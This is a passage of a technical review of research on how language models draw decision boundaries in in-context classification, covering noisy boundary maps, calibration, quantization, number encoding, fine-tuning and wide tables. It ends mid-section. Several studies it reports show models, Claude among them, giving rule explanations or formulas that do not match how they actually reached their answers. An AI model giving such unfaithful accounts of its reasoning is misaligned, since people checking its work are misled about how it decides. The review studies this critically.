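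The 2024 evidence is compatible with the 2026 result partly because class labels hide the difference between the methods. If a straight line separates Foo from Bar, a learner that fits the line and one that copies the nearest label agree at most points. In regression, the two give different numbers almost everywhere. The 2024 evidence therefore makes it unlikely that language models always copy neighbouring examples, but it doesn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 does something similar when it labels points on a plane.

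Gaussian processes describe language models' regression better than nearest neighbours do. Akata and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on functions of one variable. As the 8-billion-parameter model received more examples, its error approached that of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below the expected error of one-nearest-neighbour. The two larger models did noticeably better. But the test functions came from Gaussian processes, so any sufficiently good learner would approach the same error. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models learn well than of how they learn.

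Language models also respond to information that is not used to calculate distance. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that changing only the variable names can alter a model's prediction error by as much as 82% in some settings. A Gaussian process or nearest-neighbour classifier never uses the names, so its predictions would not change. So "distance-based" at best describes a language model's behaviour under one fixed prompt. For text, where distance is harder to define, *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports only slightly higher agreement with nearest neighbours than with the alternative it tested.

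### The model's stated rules

Language models can also describe in words how they reached an answer, and Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether those descriptions are useful. They used the same 20 tasks but changed the set-up, so that each prompt had 160 labelled examples and 40 new points. In a single call, Claude had to return the 40 labels, an explanation of its rule, and a short formula for the rule in code. The researchers then evaluated the formula across the plane and drew the resulting boundary.

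They sorted the results by eye:

| Do the predictions match the data? | Does the explanation match the data? | Tasks out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Largely | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The explanation was therefore wrong in 14 of the 20 tasks. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that a stated rule is not direct evidence of the computation behind a prediction.

Vacareanu and colleagues had already found this problem with Claude 3 Opus. In one case, the model wrote out a regression formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. The formula comes to 4,070.70, so the prediction did not come from the stated calculation. In another case, the model described its prediction as the average of the two nearest examples, numbers 50 and 54, but the prompt contained only 50 examples. Such descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a model uses nearest neighbours.

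The counts in the table measure how well the predictions and the explanations each match the data, not how well they match each other. Only the four tasks in the middle row clearly show predictions departing from the stated rule. In the ten tasks where both were wrong, Claude may have followed its own incorrect rule or done something else. Comparing the 40 labels with the formula's output on the same 40 points would show which happened in each task.

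If a model acts as a distance-based classifier, we would also roughly expect its stated rule not to match its predictions. The boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the position of every example near it, and no short formula describes that. Any compact rule that such a model states will usually be an approximation at best.

The ten tasks with poor predictions are harder to reconcile with the distance-based description. With 160 examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier should capture the outline of most of these shapes, since even the finer checkerboard would have about ten examples per square. Having to produce a rule in the same reply may have changed how Claude labelled the points, or a single reply may be less reliable than a vote over ten. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not report how closely any classical model matches the predictions from this second set-up, so their evidence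 for the distance-based description comes from prompts that asked only for labels.

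## What causes the roughness: the prompt, the numerical precision or the training

Every cell on a decision map comes from one number, the gap between the two label scores. Whatever makes the map rough has to act through that gap, so it helps to split it into three parts:

gap(x) = signal(x) + bias + error(x)

The signal is what the examples in the prompt imply about the input x. It is zero on the true boundary and usually grows with distance from it. The bias is a push towards one label that is the same for every input under a given prompt. The error is the remainder, which varies from input to input.

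The formula is a useful aid because bias and error damage a map in different ways. But a model does not compute the three parts separately, and the studies discussed here did not fit the formula to their maps.

### Bias moves the boundary and error breaks it up

Take the 50 by 50 grid again, with Foo on the left, Bar on the right and a vertical boundary down the middle. Suppose the signal has a strength of 0.1 in the two columns beside the boundary and grows by 0.2 with each column further out.

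A bias of 1 towards Foo outweighs the signal in the first five columns on the Bar side. This moves the boundary five columns to the right and gives 250 cells the wrong label, but the edge stays straight.

If there is no bias and each cell instead has its own random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, cells right beside the boundary get the wrong label 46% of the time. Cells in the tenth column from the boundary get it 3% of the time, and cells beyond the fifteenth almost never do. The wrong labels form a ragged band along the boundary, with a few isolated errors farther away.

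| Map on a 50 by 50 grid | Wrong cells | Neighbour disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 250 | 1.0% |
| Error only | about 200 | about 11% |
| Bias and error | about 290 | about 11% |
| Error only, with the signal twice as strong | about 100 | about 6% |

The last row suggests another explanation for the 2024 finding that accuracy rose with more examples while the map stayed fragmented. Extra examples may strengthen the signal without reducing the error. The map would then have fewer wrong cells but still look speckled.

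Unlike in this example, errors in neighbouring cells may be correlated. An error that is similar across a few neighbouring cells makes larger islands, and one that changes slowly across the whole map bends the boundary without breaking it. The signal may also stay weak in a corner with no examples, even far from the boundary, and a small error is then enough to make an island there.

### What calibration can repair

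Calibration corrects the label scores after the model has produced them. Most calibration methods for in-context learning estimate the bias in these scores and subtract it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that models tend to favour labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in their training text.

One standard method, contextual calibration, puts an empty query such as "N/A" after the same examples. An empty query gives no evidence for any label, so the method treats a gap that favors one label as bias. Another method, batch calibration, subtracts the average gap over a batch of test inputs.

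Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when the bias is so large that a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on text classification, using 20 pairs of label words. Two, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families, generate text from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer over several passes.

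The choice of label words strongly affected the models' answers. For ten of the pairs, Guo and Yuan kept the same movie reviews and changed only the label words. With eight examples in alternating order, all five models answered "strong" and "weak" about equally often, as they should have. With "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" at least 99% of the time.

Guo and Yuan then applied calibration to 45 collapsed cases with eight examples each. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration restored a balance between the labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. They interpret the balance in all 45 as evidence of a single shared offset. But batch calibration subtracts the average gap, which almost guarantees that both labels will appear, so the 36 cases with restored accuracy are better evidence. In the other nine, the centred gaps held no information about the input,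 so calibration could not restore accuracy.

These experiments counted correct answers and did not look for islands. The formula suggests that calibration would not remove them, because subtracting a constant does not change the error. On the example map with both bias and error, a perfect correction would move the boundary back to the middle and reduce the wrong cells from about 290 to about 200. The disagreement rate would still be about 11%.

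Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, prove a similar limit. They show that many calibration methods only shift the threshold at which the gap changes the answer. Their own method also learns a scale:

corrected gap = w × gap + b

They find w and b by holding out some of the prompt's examples, querying the model on them with the rest in the prompt, and fitting the two numbers to the known labels. A negative w swaps the sides, which helps when a model's answers are systematically backwards. On a dataset with five grades of sentiment, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, while other calibration methods reached 25%. The learned w between "negative" and "very negative" was −0.19.

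Gundem and colleagues describe this as changing the boundary's "orientation", by which they mean its direction along the scale of gaps, not its angle on a plane. With two labels, the corrected gap still depends only on the original gap, so no choice of w and b can separate a cell on an island from a correctly labelled cell elsewhere with the same gap.

Another part of the method might smooth a map, though. Gundem and colleagues average the predictions from several subsets of the examples, which should partly cancel any error that changes with the subset. Accuracy generally improved with more subsets, but each subset needs its own pass through the model. With four examples in the prompt, going from one subset to six increased the time for 256 inputs from 23 to 135 seconds. All their datasets were text and they drew no maps of the input space, so the effect on islands is a guess.

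### Reordering the examples and renaming the labels

When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the 32 examples in the prompt for Llama 3 8B, the model's decision boundary changed with each order, although an ideal learner's boundary would have stayed the same.

Reordering the examples in the prompt could change the bias, which would shift the boundary across the map, or the error, which would move the islands. The coloured cells make these two effects hard to distinguish, but the logits make it easy. For each order, one can average the logit gap over the whole grid. The difference between two orders' averages shows how the bias changed, and subtracting it from the change in the gap at each point gives the change in error.

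The same data would show how much of the roughness comes from the order of the examples. If each shuffle gave every cell an independent error, averaging the gaps from five orders would cut the error's standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, and the example map would have about 90 wrong cells instead of 200. Any islands that remained after averaging would need another explanation.

Guo and Yuan have some evidence on whether a shuffle changes the bias or the error. Regular patterns in the order of the examples strongly affected the bias in some cases. When the labels "ancient" and "modern" alternated in the prompt, three of the five models almost always answered "ancient". When all the "ancient" examples came before the "modern" ones, all five models mostly answered "modern". Random orders had much less effect. Guo and Yuan shuffled the examples ten times for each of six combinations of model and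 label pair, and the bias never changed direction. The 2024 orders were also shuffles, so the differences between those maps may come more from the error than from the bias. This reading is tentative because Guo and Yuan used sentences and only eight examples.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the label names for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Predictions flipped when "Foo" and "Bar" changed places, so the researchers infer that the models still rely on prior associations with the words.

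A bias towards a word would have this effect. Suppose a model favours "Foo" by 1, as in the example map. Swapping the names makes the bias push the boundary five columns to the left instead of five to the right. The ten columns between the two positions, 500 cells or a fifth of the map, then change class. A user could cancel this bias by running both versions of the prompt and averaging the gap between the two classes.

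Guo and Yuan could often see such a bias before the model had read any examples. In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model collapsed to the label it had preferred without examples. Word frequency predicted the direction of collapse poorly, getting it right in only 7 of the 14 cases where one word was much more common than the other.

The order of the examples and the names of the labels therefore clearly affect where the boundary runs. They do not seem to explain why it is rough, because Zhao and colleagues found irregular boundaries with every order and every pair of names they tried.

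### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, while four bits can represent only 16. Zhao and colleagues compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 7B on a linear task. In the 4-bit version, red regions around red in-context examples turned blue. The predictions changed mainly where the 8-bit model gave each label a probability near 50%.

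Any small disturbance would flip labels in the same places. If coarser weights change the gap by 0.5, a gap of 0.2 may change sign but a gap of 3 will not. So the clustering near 50% mostly confirms that the gap is small there. The direction of the change is more informative. Zhao and colleagues describe cells changing from red to blue, which looks more like a shift in bias than random errors, which would change cells in both directions.

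The test did not include a 16-bit version of the model, so it cannot show whether 8-bit weights already add some specks. The 8-bit weights are unlikely to be the main cause of the roughness. Zhao and colleagues say they mapped the open models at 8 bits, and the boundaries became much smoother after the right kind of fine-tuning. Unless they raised the precision for those later maps, 8 bits are enough for a fairly smooth boundary.

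### Numbers written as text

A language model receives "64 24" as text and has to infer that it describes a position. If the model represents some numbers less accurately than others, the error would vary from input to input, which could explain the islands.

Researchers usually study this with probes, simple models trained to recover a number from the language model's internal activity. The results are mostly encouraging. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, a linear probe can almost perfectly recover the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B, one of the models in the 2024 study. It also reports that this accuracy depends on fitting the probe to very specific prompt formats.

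Researchers still disagree about the shape of the representation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found wave-like patterns, contradicting an earlier claim that the encoding is linear. For instance, a wave with a period of 10 has the same height at 24, 34 and 44, so it tracks the last digit. Several waves together can identify a number exactly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the waves persist throughout the model and that their precision determines how accurately the model does arithmetic.

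So the models in the 2024 study probably had fairly exact information about the coordinates. They may not have used it well, since a probe can find information that has little influence on the answer.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they used it well. When researchers asked models how similar pairs of numbers are, the answers were explained by both the distance between the numbers, on a partly logarithmic scale, and the edit distance between their digits, which is the number of characters one must change to turn one string into the other. The edit distance from 39 to 89 is smaller than from 39 to 40, because only one digit differs instead of two.

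If this mixture affects classification, examples at 39 would influence a query at 40 too little, and examples at 48 or 90 would influence it too much. The errors would then follow the digits, forming breaks or stripes at multiples of ten rather than random specks. This pattern might be visible in the maps that Confavreux and colleagues drew of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a simpler explanation, that the model handles long decimals poorly. They rounded the inputs of their eleven benchmark datasets to one, four or eight decimal places. Rounding did not change the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 or the conventional methods.

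This is good evidence that long decimals do not explain Claude's poor results on those tables. It is weak evidence about roughness, because the researchers measured accuracy and did not draw boundaries for the rounded data. Most of the datasets also had many features, and Claude did badly on them at every level of rounding. Rounding also shortens the numerals but still leaves them as text. The printed 2024 prompt uses two-digit whole numbers, so it had no long decimals to round.

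### Two protocols and two sets of models

Claude Opus 4.6's maps were much like a Gaussian process's, while the 2024 models' maps were fragmented even on linear tasks. The two studies differ in nearly everything that can affect a map, so we can't conclude from this comparison that better models have smoother boundaries.

| | Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) |
|---|---|---|
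| Models | Seven, from 2024 or earlier | Claude Opus 4.6, with a check on Qwen3-235B |
| Tasks | Linear, circle and moon | 20 shapes |
| In-context examples | 128 in the main comparison | 60 |
| Grid | 50 by 50 | 20 by 20 |
| Query points per call | One | 100, in shuffled order |
| Form of the answer | A single token | Written text, one line per point |
| Reading of the label | Larger logit for open models, generated token for closed ones | Written label, sampled at temperature 1.0 |
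| Readings per point | One | Majority vote of ten |

The coarser grid and the vote would make a 2026 map look smoother whichever model was used. Labelling 100 points in one reply could smooth it further, because the labels already given to nearby points are in the model's context when it labels the next one, and it may repeat them for consistency. The 2024 protocol labels each point separately.

The vote would not remove an error that depends on the coordinates themselves, or one that depends on the order of the 60 examples if that order stayed the same in all ten runs.

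Running each model under the other study's protocol would separate these explanations. If Llama 3 8B's fragments disappeared with a 20 by 20 grid and ten votes, the protocol would account for much of the difference. (The smaller model might be unable to reliably write 100 labels in the right format.) If Claude Opus 4.6 drew a clean 50 by 50 map from single queries, the case that better models produce smoother boundaries would be much stronger.

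The second test would cost about $20 in input tokens. Its 2,500 queries, at roughly 1,500 tokens each, come to under 4 million tokens, and Garnelo and Czarnecki list a price of $5 per million. Until someone runs the test, the difference between the studies is weak evidence about progress in the models.

### Training on the task

Unlike the changes to the prompt, some kinds of further training did make the maps smooth.

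Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the same 128 examples that appeared in its prompt, and the boundary stayed rough. (The main text names the model as Llama 3 8B, but the appendix shows two such maps for Llama 2 7B.) A shortage of data does not fully explain the roughness, because conventional classifiers produced smoother boundaries from a single task's examples. Many different boundaries can fit the labels at 128 points, and the language model apparently learned an irregular one.

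They then fine-tuned on 1,000 different tasks, which were linear, circular or moon-shaped with equal probability. For each task they drew 256 labelled points, showed the model between 8 and 128 of them as examples, and trained it to predict the labels of the rest. In symbols, for a task with m examples, training maximised

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier points and labels), for i from m + 1 to 256.

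The boundary changes with every task, so to do well the model has to get better at inferring it from the examples rather than memorising one boundary.

The maps became smoother for all four Llama models tested, which ranged from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues made the test tasks harder than the training ones, with the classes closer together and more noise, but they used the same three shapes. In the circle task, the inner circle's radius was 10% to 40% of the outer one's in training and 50% to 90% in testing.

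As Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure, the 256 points come from the grid that covers the whole rectangle. If so, the fine-tuning also taught the model what to answer in the empty corners, where the prompt's examples give the least information, and this may have made the improvement easier.

More surprisingly, Llama 3 8B also drew smoother boundaries on circles, moons, and tasks with three or four labels after being fine-tuned only on linear tasks with two labels. It seems to have learned something more general than how to draw straight lines, since that alone would have failed on the circles. It may have learned to treat the two numbers as coordinates and to give nearby points the same label.

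#### Which layers matter

Zhao and colleagues trained different parts of Llama 3 8B separately to see where the improvement comes from. The embedding layer, at the bottom of the network, turns each token into a list of numbers. The attention layers in the middle pass information between tokens, and the output head at the top turns the final result into logits. Training the embedding or attention layers made the boundary smoother, while training the output head helped less.

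This suggests that the roughness arises before the output head. With two labels, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, which is the head's input. Retraining the head changes the weights but not the hidden state. If the hidden state changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, new weights can hide only part of the roughness.

Bias may arise in a different place from the islands. Guo and Yuan followed the gap through Llama 3's layers and found that it stayed near zero until the last few, where it moved towards one label. If both findings hold for the same task, adjusting the output could correct the bias without addressing the source of the islands. This is still speculative because the two studies used different tasks.

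Zhao and colleagues also froze the whole network and trained new input or output layers attached to it. The new input layer received the raw numbers instead of text. Training the input side again gave smoother maps than training the output side. Training the ordinary embedding layer also helped, even though that model still read text, so the roughness may not come only from writing numbers as text. Text may make the task harder without making a smooth boundary impossible.

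Some small transformers trained from scratch produced smooth boundaries. The smallest of these had 3 layers and 0.1 million parameters, so neither the transformer design nor a lack of parameters forces the boundary to be rough.

#### Adding examples where the model is unsure

Zhao and colleagues also smoothed the boundary without changing any weights, by choosing extra examples carefully. Their method, active sampling, works in rounds:

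1. Map the boundary with the current examples.
2. Compute the uncertainty at each grid point. The measure is entropy, which for two labels is highest when each has a probability of 50%.
3. Pick the most uncertain points that are also far apart from one another.
4. Label those points, add them to the prompt and start again.

As the prompt grew from 32 to 256 examples, adding the points the model was least certain about gave smoother boundaries and higher test accuracy than adding random points. In the formula, this strengthens the signal where it is weakest. The method would miss islands where the model is confidently wrong, so its success suggests that many of the islands lie where the gap is small.

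Zhao and colleagues labeled the new points with a logistic regression model they had trained on a larger dataset, where it was perfectly accurate. Anyone with such a classifier would not need the language model, and anyone without one would have to obtain labels for the points near the boundary, which are often the hardest to label correctly. The method also needs probabilities for every grid point in each round, so it suits small problems and models whose logits are accessible.

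### Later work on synthetic tasks

Other researchers have since trained language models on synthetic tables at a larger scale, but to raise accuracy rather than smooth boundaries. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tabular tasks alone. Accuracy on real tasks from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and it fell noticeably on almost none of them.

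With 16 examples in the prompt, the original model scored 53.9%, well below nearest neighbours at 60.1%. After training, it scored 63.1%, close to a random forest at 63.5%. The training tables were artificial and the test data were real, so the model must have learned something about classification in general. This fits the 2024 result that training on one kind of task carries over to others. The improvement is indirect evidence about roughness, because a large gain in accuracy can come from moving a boundary as well as from smoothing it.

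Some researchers train transformers for tables from the start. The best-known example, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic tables, according to *Real-TabPFN* (2025). *Real-TabPFN* reports that further training on real tables improved performance on 29 small datasets.

### What the training results say about the cause

These results make ordinary pretraining the most likely cause of the roughness. Predicting text does little to train a model to treat two numbers as coordinates or to change the label only once along a line. A modest amount of training on tasks that reward this behavior made the maps smoother without changing the network's basic design. The prompt and the precision of the weights mostly affect which cells change label.

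However, the smoother map after fine-tuning does not show what caused the roughness. Fine-tuning could have reduced the error, or it could have strengthened the signal enough that the same error rarely changed the predicted label. Comparing the logits before and after training could distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the error shrank, the logit gap should vary less between neighbouring points after training. If the signal grew, the gap should vary as much as before, but its average size on each side of the boundary should be larger.

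Training may also have biased the models toward smooth boundaries. *GeneICL* (2026), a paper on a model for gene-activity data, notes that in-context models for tables depend strongly on the distribution of tasks they trained on. The developers of TabForestPFN, a TabPFN variant, added training tasks with more complex decision boundaries. Zhao and colleagues' 1,000 tasks all had simple boundaries, so their fine-tuned models might smooth away islands that belong in the data. A checkerboard with small squares would be a good test of this.

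## Whether two-dimensional results hold for many features and for text

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from points on a plane. Real tables often have dozens of columns, and sentences have no coordinates until someone assigns them. A grid of test points can't cover either kind of data, so researchers have had to study these boundaries less directly.

### Sentences reduced to two numbers

Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study included a test on six language datasets. They reduced each text to two numbers with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. They then gave Llama 3 8B the numbers and the labels, without the text, and mapped its answers. The maps were irregular, much like those for the synthetic tasks.

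t-SNE usually starts from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that another model has computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the distances between embeddings it calculates a probability pᵢⱼ that texts i and j are neighbours. It then places the texts on a plane, calculates a similar probability qᵢⱼ from their positions there, and moves the points around to make

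Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

as small as possible. Close neighbours mostly stay together, but the distances between separate groups mean little.

These maps provide little evidence about boundaries in text itself. A film review that calls the plot dull might reach the model as "37 12", so the model can't use what it knows about the word "dull". The task is the same as before, except that the points are arranged less neatly.

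The grid points are also a problem because t-SNE positions only the texts it receives and has no formula for turning a position back into a sentence. A grid point halfway between two reviews therefore corresponds to no particular review, and an island on the map may not correspond to any text that a person could write.

Some of the irregularity may come from t-SNE, which doesn't use the labels. It can place positive and negative reviews of the same film side by side, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would also produce a ragged boundary there. Still, the test suggests that the roughness isn't limited to linear, circular and moon-shaped datasets.

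### Accuracy falls as columns are added

Garnelo and Czarnecki studied wider tables directly. They started with 19 small datasets and first checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 already knew them. They removed every row of one class from each dataset's examples, then asked it to label those rows. A classifier that learns only from the prompt can't name a class it has never seen, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer.

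They discarded four datasets that Claude seemed to have memorised and four on which no conventional method beat guessing. That left 11 datasets, nine real and two artificial, with 4 to 60 columns each.

They then replaced the columns of each dataset with weighted sums of the original columns, using randomly drawn weights. The number of new columns went up in powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on), and the last step used as many as the original table had.

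This experiment covered 11 datasets, not the 31 stated in the paper's abstract. The column counts of the 11 datasets give 60 combinations of dataset and width, and 25 train-test splits for each make 1,500 calls, exactly the number listed in the paper. The 31 may be the 11 datasets plus the 20 two-dimensional tasks used in a follow-up, though the paper doesn't explain it.

Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the tables gained columns. Its score dropped by an average of 0.009 per added column, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the best conventional method. The other methods stayed level or gained up to 0.012 per column. On most datasets, Claude did no better than guessing once there were about 16 columns.

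The correlation between width and Claude's score is only −0.21, so width accounts for about 4% of the variation in a straight-line fit, partly because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. The direction of the trend is more convincing, because scores fall as width grows even though wider projections keep more of the original information and should make the task easier.

#### Flat tasks in wide tables

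The follow-up experiment removes the differences between real datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki took their two-dimensional tasks and used random weights to spread each point over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns. Suppose the point is (0.5, −0.2) and the four new columns are:

- 0.3x + 0.8y
- −0.6x + 0.1y
- 0.9x − 0.4y
- −0.2x − 0.7y

The model then receives the row −0.01, −0.32, 0.53, 0.04. Any two of these columns determine the original point, so a learner could ignore the other two, or the other 62 if there were 64 columns.

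Every conventional method stayed level or improved while Claude got rapidly worse, so the decline is hard to attribute to the real datasets.

It also counts against a literal reading of the claim that Claude is a distance-based classifier, which was based on its behaviour in two dimensions. If the random weights average zero, distances between rows of 64 columns are proportional to the original distances to within about 10%, so a nearest-neighbour rule would give nearly the same answers as in two dimensions. Claude's method may only resemble a distance rule when there are two numbers to compare, or Claude may compare rows by distance and make more mistakes as the rows get longer.

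#### Other explanations for the decline

Adding columns also lengthens the prompt, which could itself lower accuracy. Garnelo and Czarnecki partly tested for this by adding the correct label as one more column, for test rows as well as examples. Claude found the column and copied it almost without error in most tables, including those with 60 columns, so it can read a wide table. But copying one column is much easier than combining thirty, so a long prompt could still lower accuracy on the harder task.

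Overlap between the classes doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers shifted one class until it no longer overlapped the other, the conventional methods succeeded, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

This result is narrow because only one model was tested on the wide tables, and it answered in one reply without tools. A model that can run code could fit a random forest instead. Training may also reduce the weakness, since *MachineLearningLM* reported large gains on real tables after further training on synthetic ones. Garnelo's employer sells models for this kind of data, so an independent repeat would be more valuable here than for the two-dimensional result.

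### No conventional classifier makes the same predictions

On the wider tables, the top 30 of the 252 classical models each agreed with Claude on 64.0% to 64.8% of predictions. These models included methods as different as shallow random forests and very smooth Gaussian processes.

The closest classical model agreed with Claude hardly more often than a perfectly accurate classifier would have. In the experiment on chunk sizes, Claude labelled 64.3% of test rows correctly on the 11 datasets, so a classifier that was always right would have agreed with it about 64.3% of the time. The closest classical model therefore seems to capture very little of what is distinctive about Claude's mistakes.

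Garnelo and Czarnecki also considered whether Claude might be an ordinary classifier that guesses more often as columns are added. For each classical model, they replaced a share z of its predictions with the most common label, where

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × columns + b)))

and they tuned a and b to make the agreement with Claude as high as possible. The average gain for the top 30 was 0.38 percentage points, and the largest was 0.64.

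They conclude that noise doesn't explain Claude's behaviour, but the small gain is weak evidence for this. At a given width, the expected agreement after adding noise is

(1 − z) × (model's agreement) + z × (most common label's agreement)

which is a weighted average of two numbers, so it can never exceed the larger one. Adding noise helps only if constant guessing matches Claude better than the model does.

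Suppose Claude followed a nearest-neighbour rule but gave the most common label instead on a random 40% of rows. If the rule gives that label half the time, a clean nearest-neighbour classifier would agree with Claude on 80% of rows. Adding the correct amount of noise to that classifier would lower the agreement to 76%, because two independent sets of random errors mostly fall on different rows. The tuning would therefore set the noise to zero and show no gain, even though the noisy description was correct.

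The tie at the top of the ranking is better evidence. In this example, a rival classifier that matched the nearest-neighbour rule on 85% of rows would agree with Claude on only about 71%, so the true rule would stand out, but no model in the real ranking does. Very heavy noise could still hide a true rule among them, because its lead over rivals shrinks as the noise grows.

None of this measures roughness. A model can lose accuracy in wide tables because its boundary is in the wrong place, the boundary breaks into islands, or the model gives nearly every row the same label. One test that needs fairly few queries would be to pick two rows of a wide table, query 50 evenly spaced points on the line between them, and count how often the label changes. If a linear rule separates two labels, the correct label changes at most once along any straight line, so every further change suggests roughness.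 The planes through three data points that Somepalli and colleagues used for images would also work, but they would need more queries.

### Retrieved examples and real text

*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), by Harshita Narnoli and Mihai Surdeanu, provides the best evidence on whether language models act like distance-based classifiers on text. They had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 7B classify texts from six datasets with 2 to 10 labels each. For each test text, the prompt included as examples the 1, 10, 20 or 30 training texts with the most similar embeddings. They gave the same examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier and to logistic regression, which fits a linear boundary.

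They measure agreement between two classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two classifiers agree on 85% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

A human annotator also judged which retrieved examples were relevant to each test text. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples. The kappas and relevance figures are based on 50 test texts per dataset, and the accuracies are based on about 900 to 1,700.

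| Dataset and task | Relevant examples | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Kappa with nearest neighbours | Kappa with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 79% | 88% | 89% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 76% | 78% | 78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| News Category (topic) | 66% | 82% | 87% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 60% | 72% | 92% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
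| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 31% | 59% | 58% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 21% | 46% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed more with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression on the four datasets where most examples were relevant, and more with logistic regression on the other two. On AuTexTification, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours were almost equally accurate, but they agreed little more often than would be expected by chance.

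Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that language models behave like nearest neighbours when the examples are relevant, and otherwise rely on what they learned in training. The second claim is plausible. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate with a single example, while nearest neighbours got 68%, so the model had clearly learned in training to recognise a positive film review.

The evidence that the language models behave more like nearest neighbours than logistic regression is much weaker. On the two news datasets, the difference in kappa is 0.03, or about one text in 50. Across the six datasets, GPT-4o-mini's kappas in the table average 0.49 for nearest neighbours and 0.48 for logistic regression. For Llama with 20 examples, logistic regression has the higher average, at 0.61 compared with 0.56. The comparison also mixes up the method and its input, because the neighbours are chosen using embeddings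 while logistic regression uses weighted word counts.

The evidence for the link with relevance comes from six datasets. With 20 examples in the prompt, the correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.795 for GPT-4o-mini, just below the 0.811 needed for significance at the 5% level with six data points.

There is a simpler reading of the agreement with nearest neighbours. Because every retrieved example is a neighbour and each has one vote, the nearest-neighbour prediction is just the most common label in the prompt. A language model that favoured frequent labels without comparing any texts would agree with it too, and such a bias is well known. (A version that weighted the votes by similarity had nearly the same accuracy, so it doesn't help to separate the two readings.)

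The design also leaves no single boundary to examine, because a decision boundary is defined for one fixed prompt and here the prompt changes with every test text. The results are evidence about how models use retrieved examples, as many practical systems do, but they can't show whether a boundary in text has islands.

### Asking a model where its boundary is

If mapping the boundary is impractical, one could ask the model what would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. In one example, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model suggests a blood pressure of 110. The suggestion is valid if the model predicts low risk when given the altered patient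 data in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would also lead the model to predict low risk.

To check minimality one must know the whole boundary, so Mayne and colleagues built three datasets small enough to query completely:

- **Income:** age and education, with 1,920 combinations
- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 combinations
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 combinations

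The model predicts yes or no for every combination, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tasks rely on information about incomes, houses and health from the model's training, and the paper describes no labelled examples in the prompts. The boundaries therefore come from training, unlike those in the rest of the literature on in-context learning.

The distance between two inputs is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. In the income data, ages run from 17 to 96, so changing only the age by 8 years gives a distance of (8/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.05.

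The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, which reasons at length before it answers. When they asked for any change that would flip the prediction, the suggestions usually worked but were much larger than necessary. All of o3's suggestions flipped the prediction, but they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 0.16 on the income data, equivalent to 25 years of age, and by 0.42 and 0.50 on the other two datasets. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house size in the dataset 46% of the time.

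When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made edits that were too small. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of edits were the true minimum, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Rewording the request and using other definitions of distance made little difference in tests with Llama 3.3 70B.

#### Why the models miss

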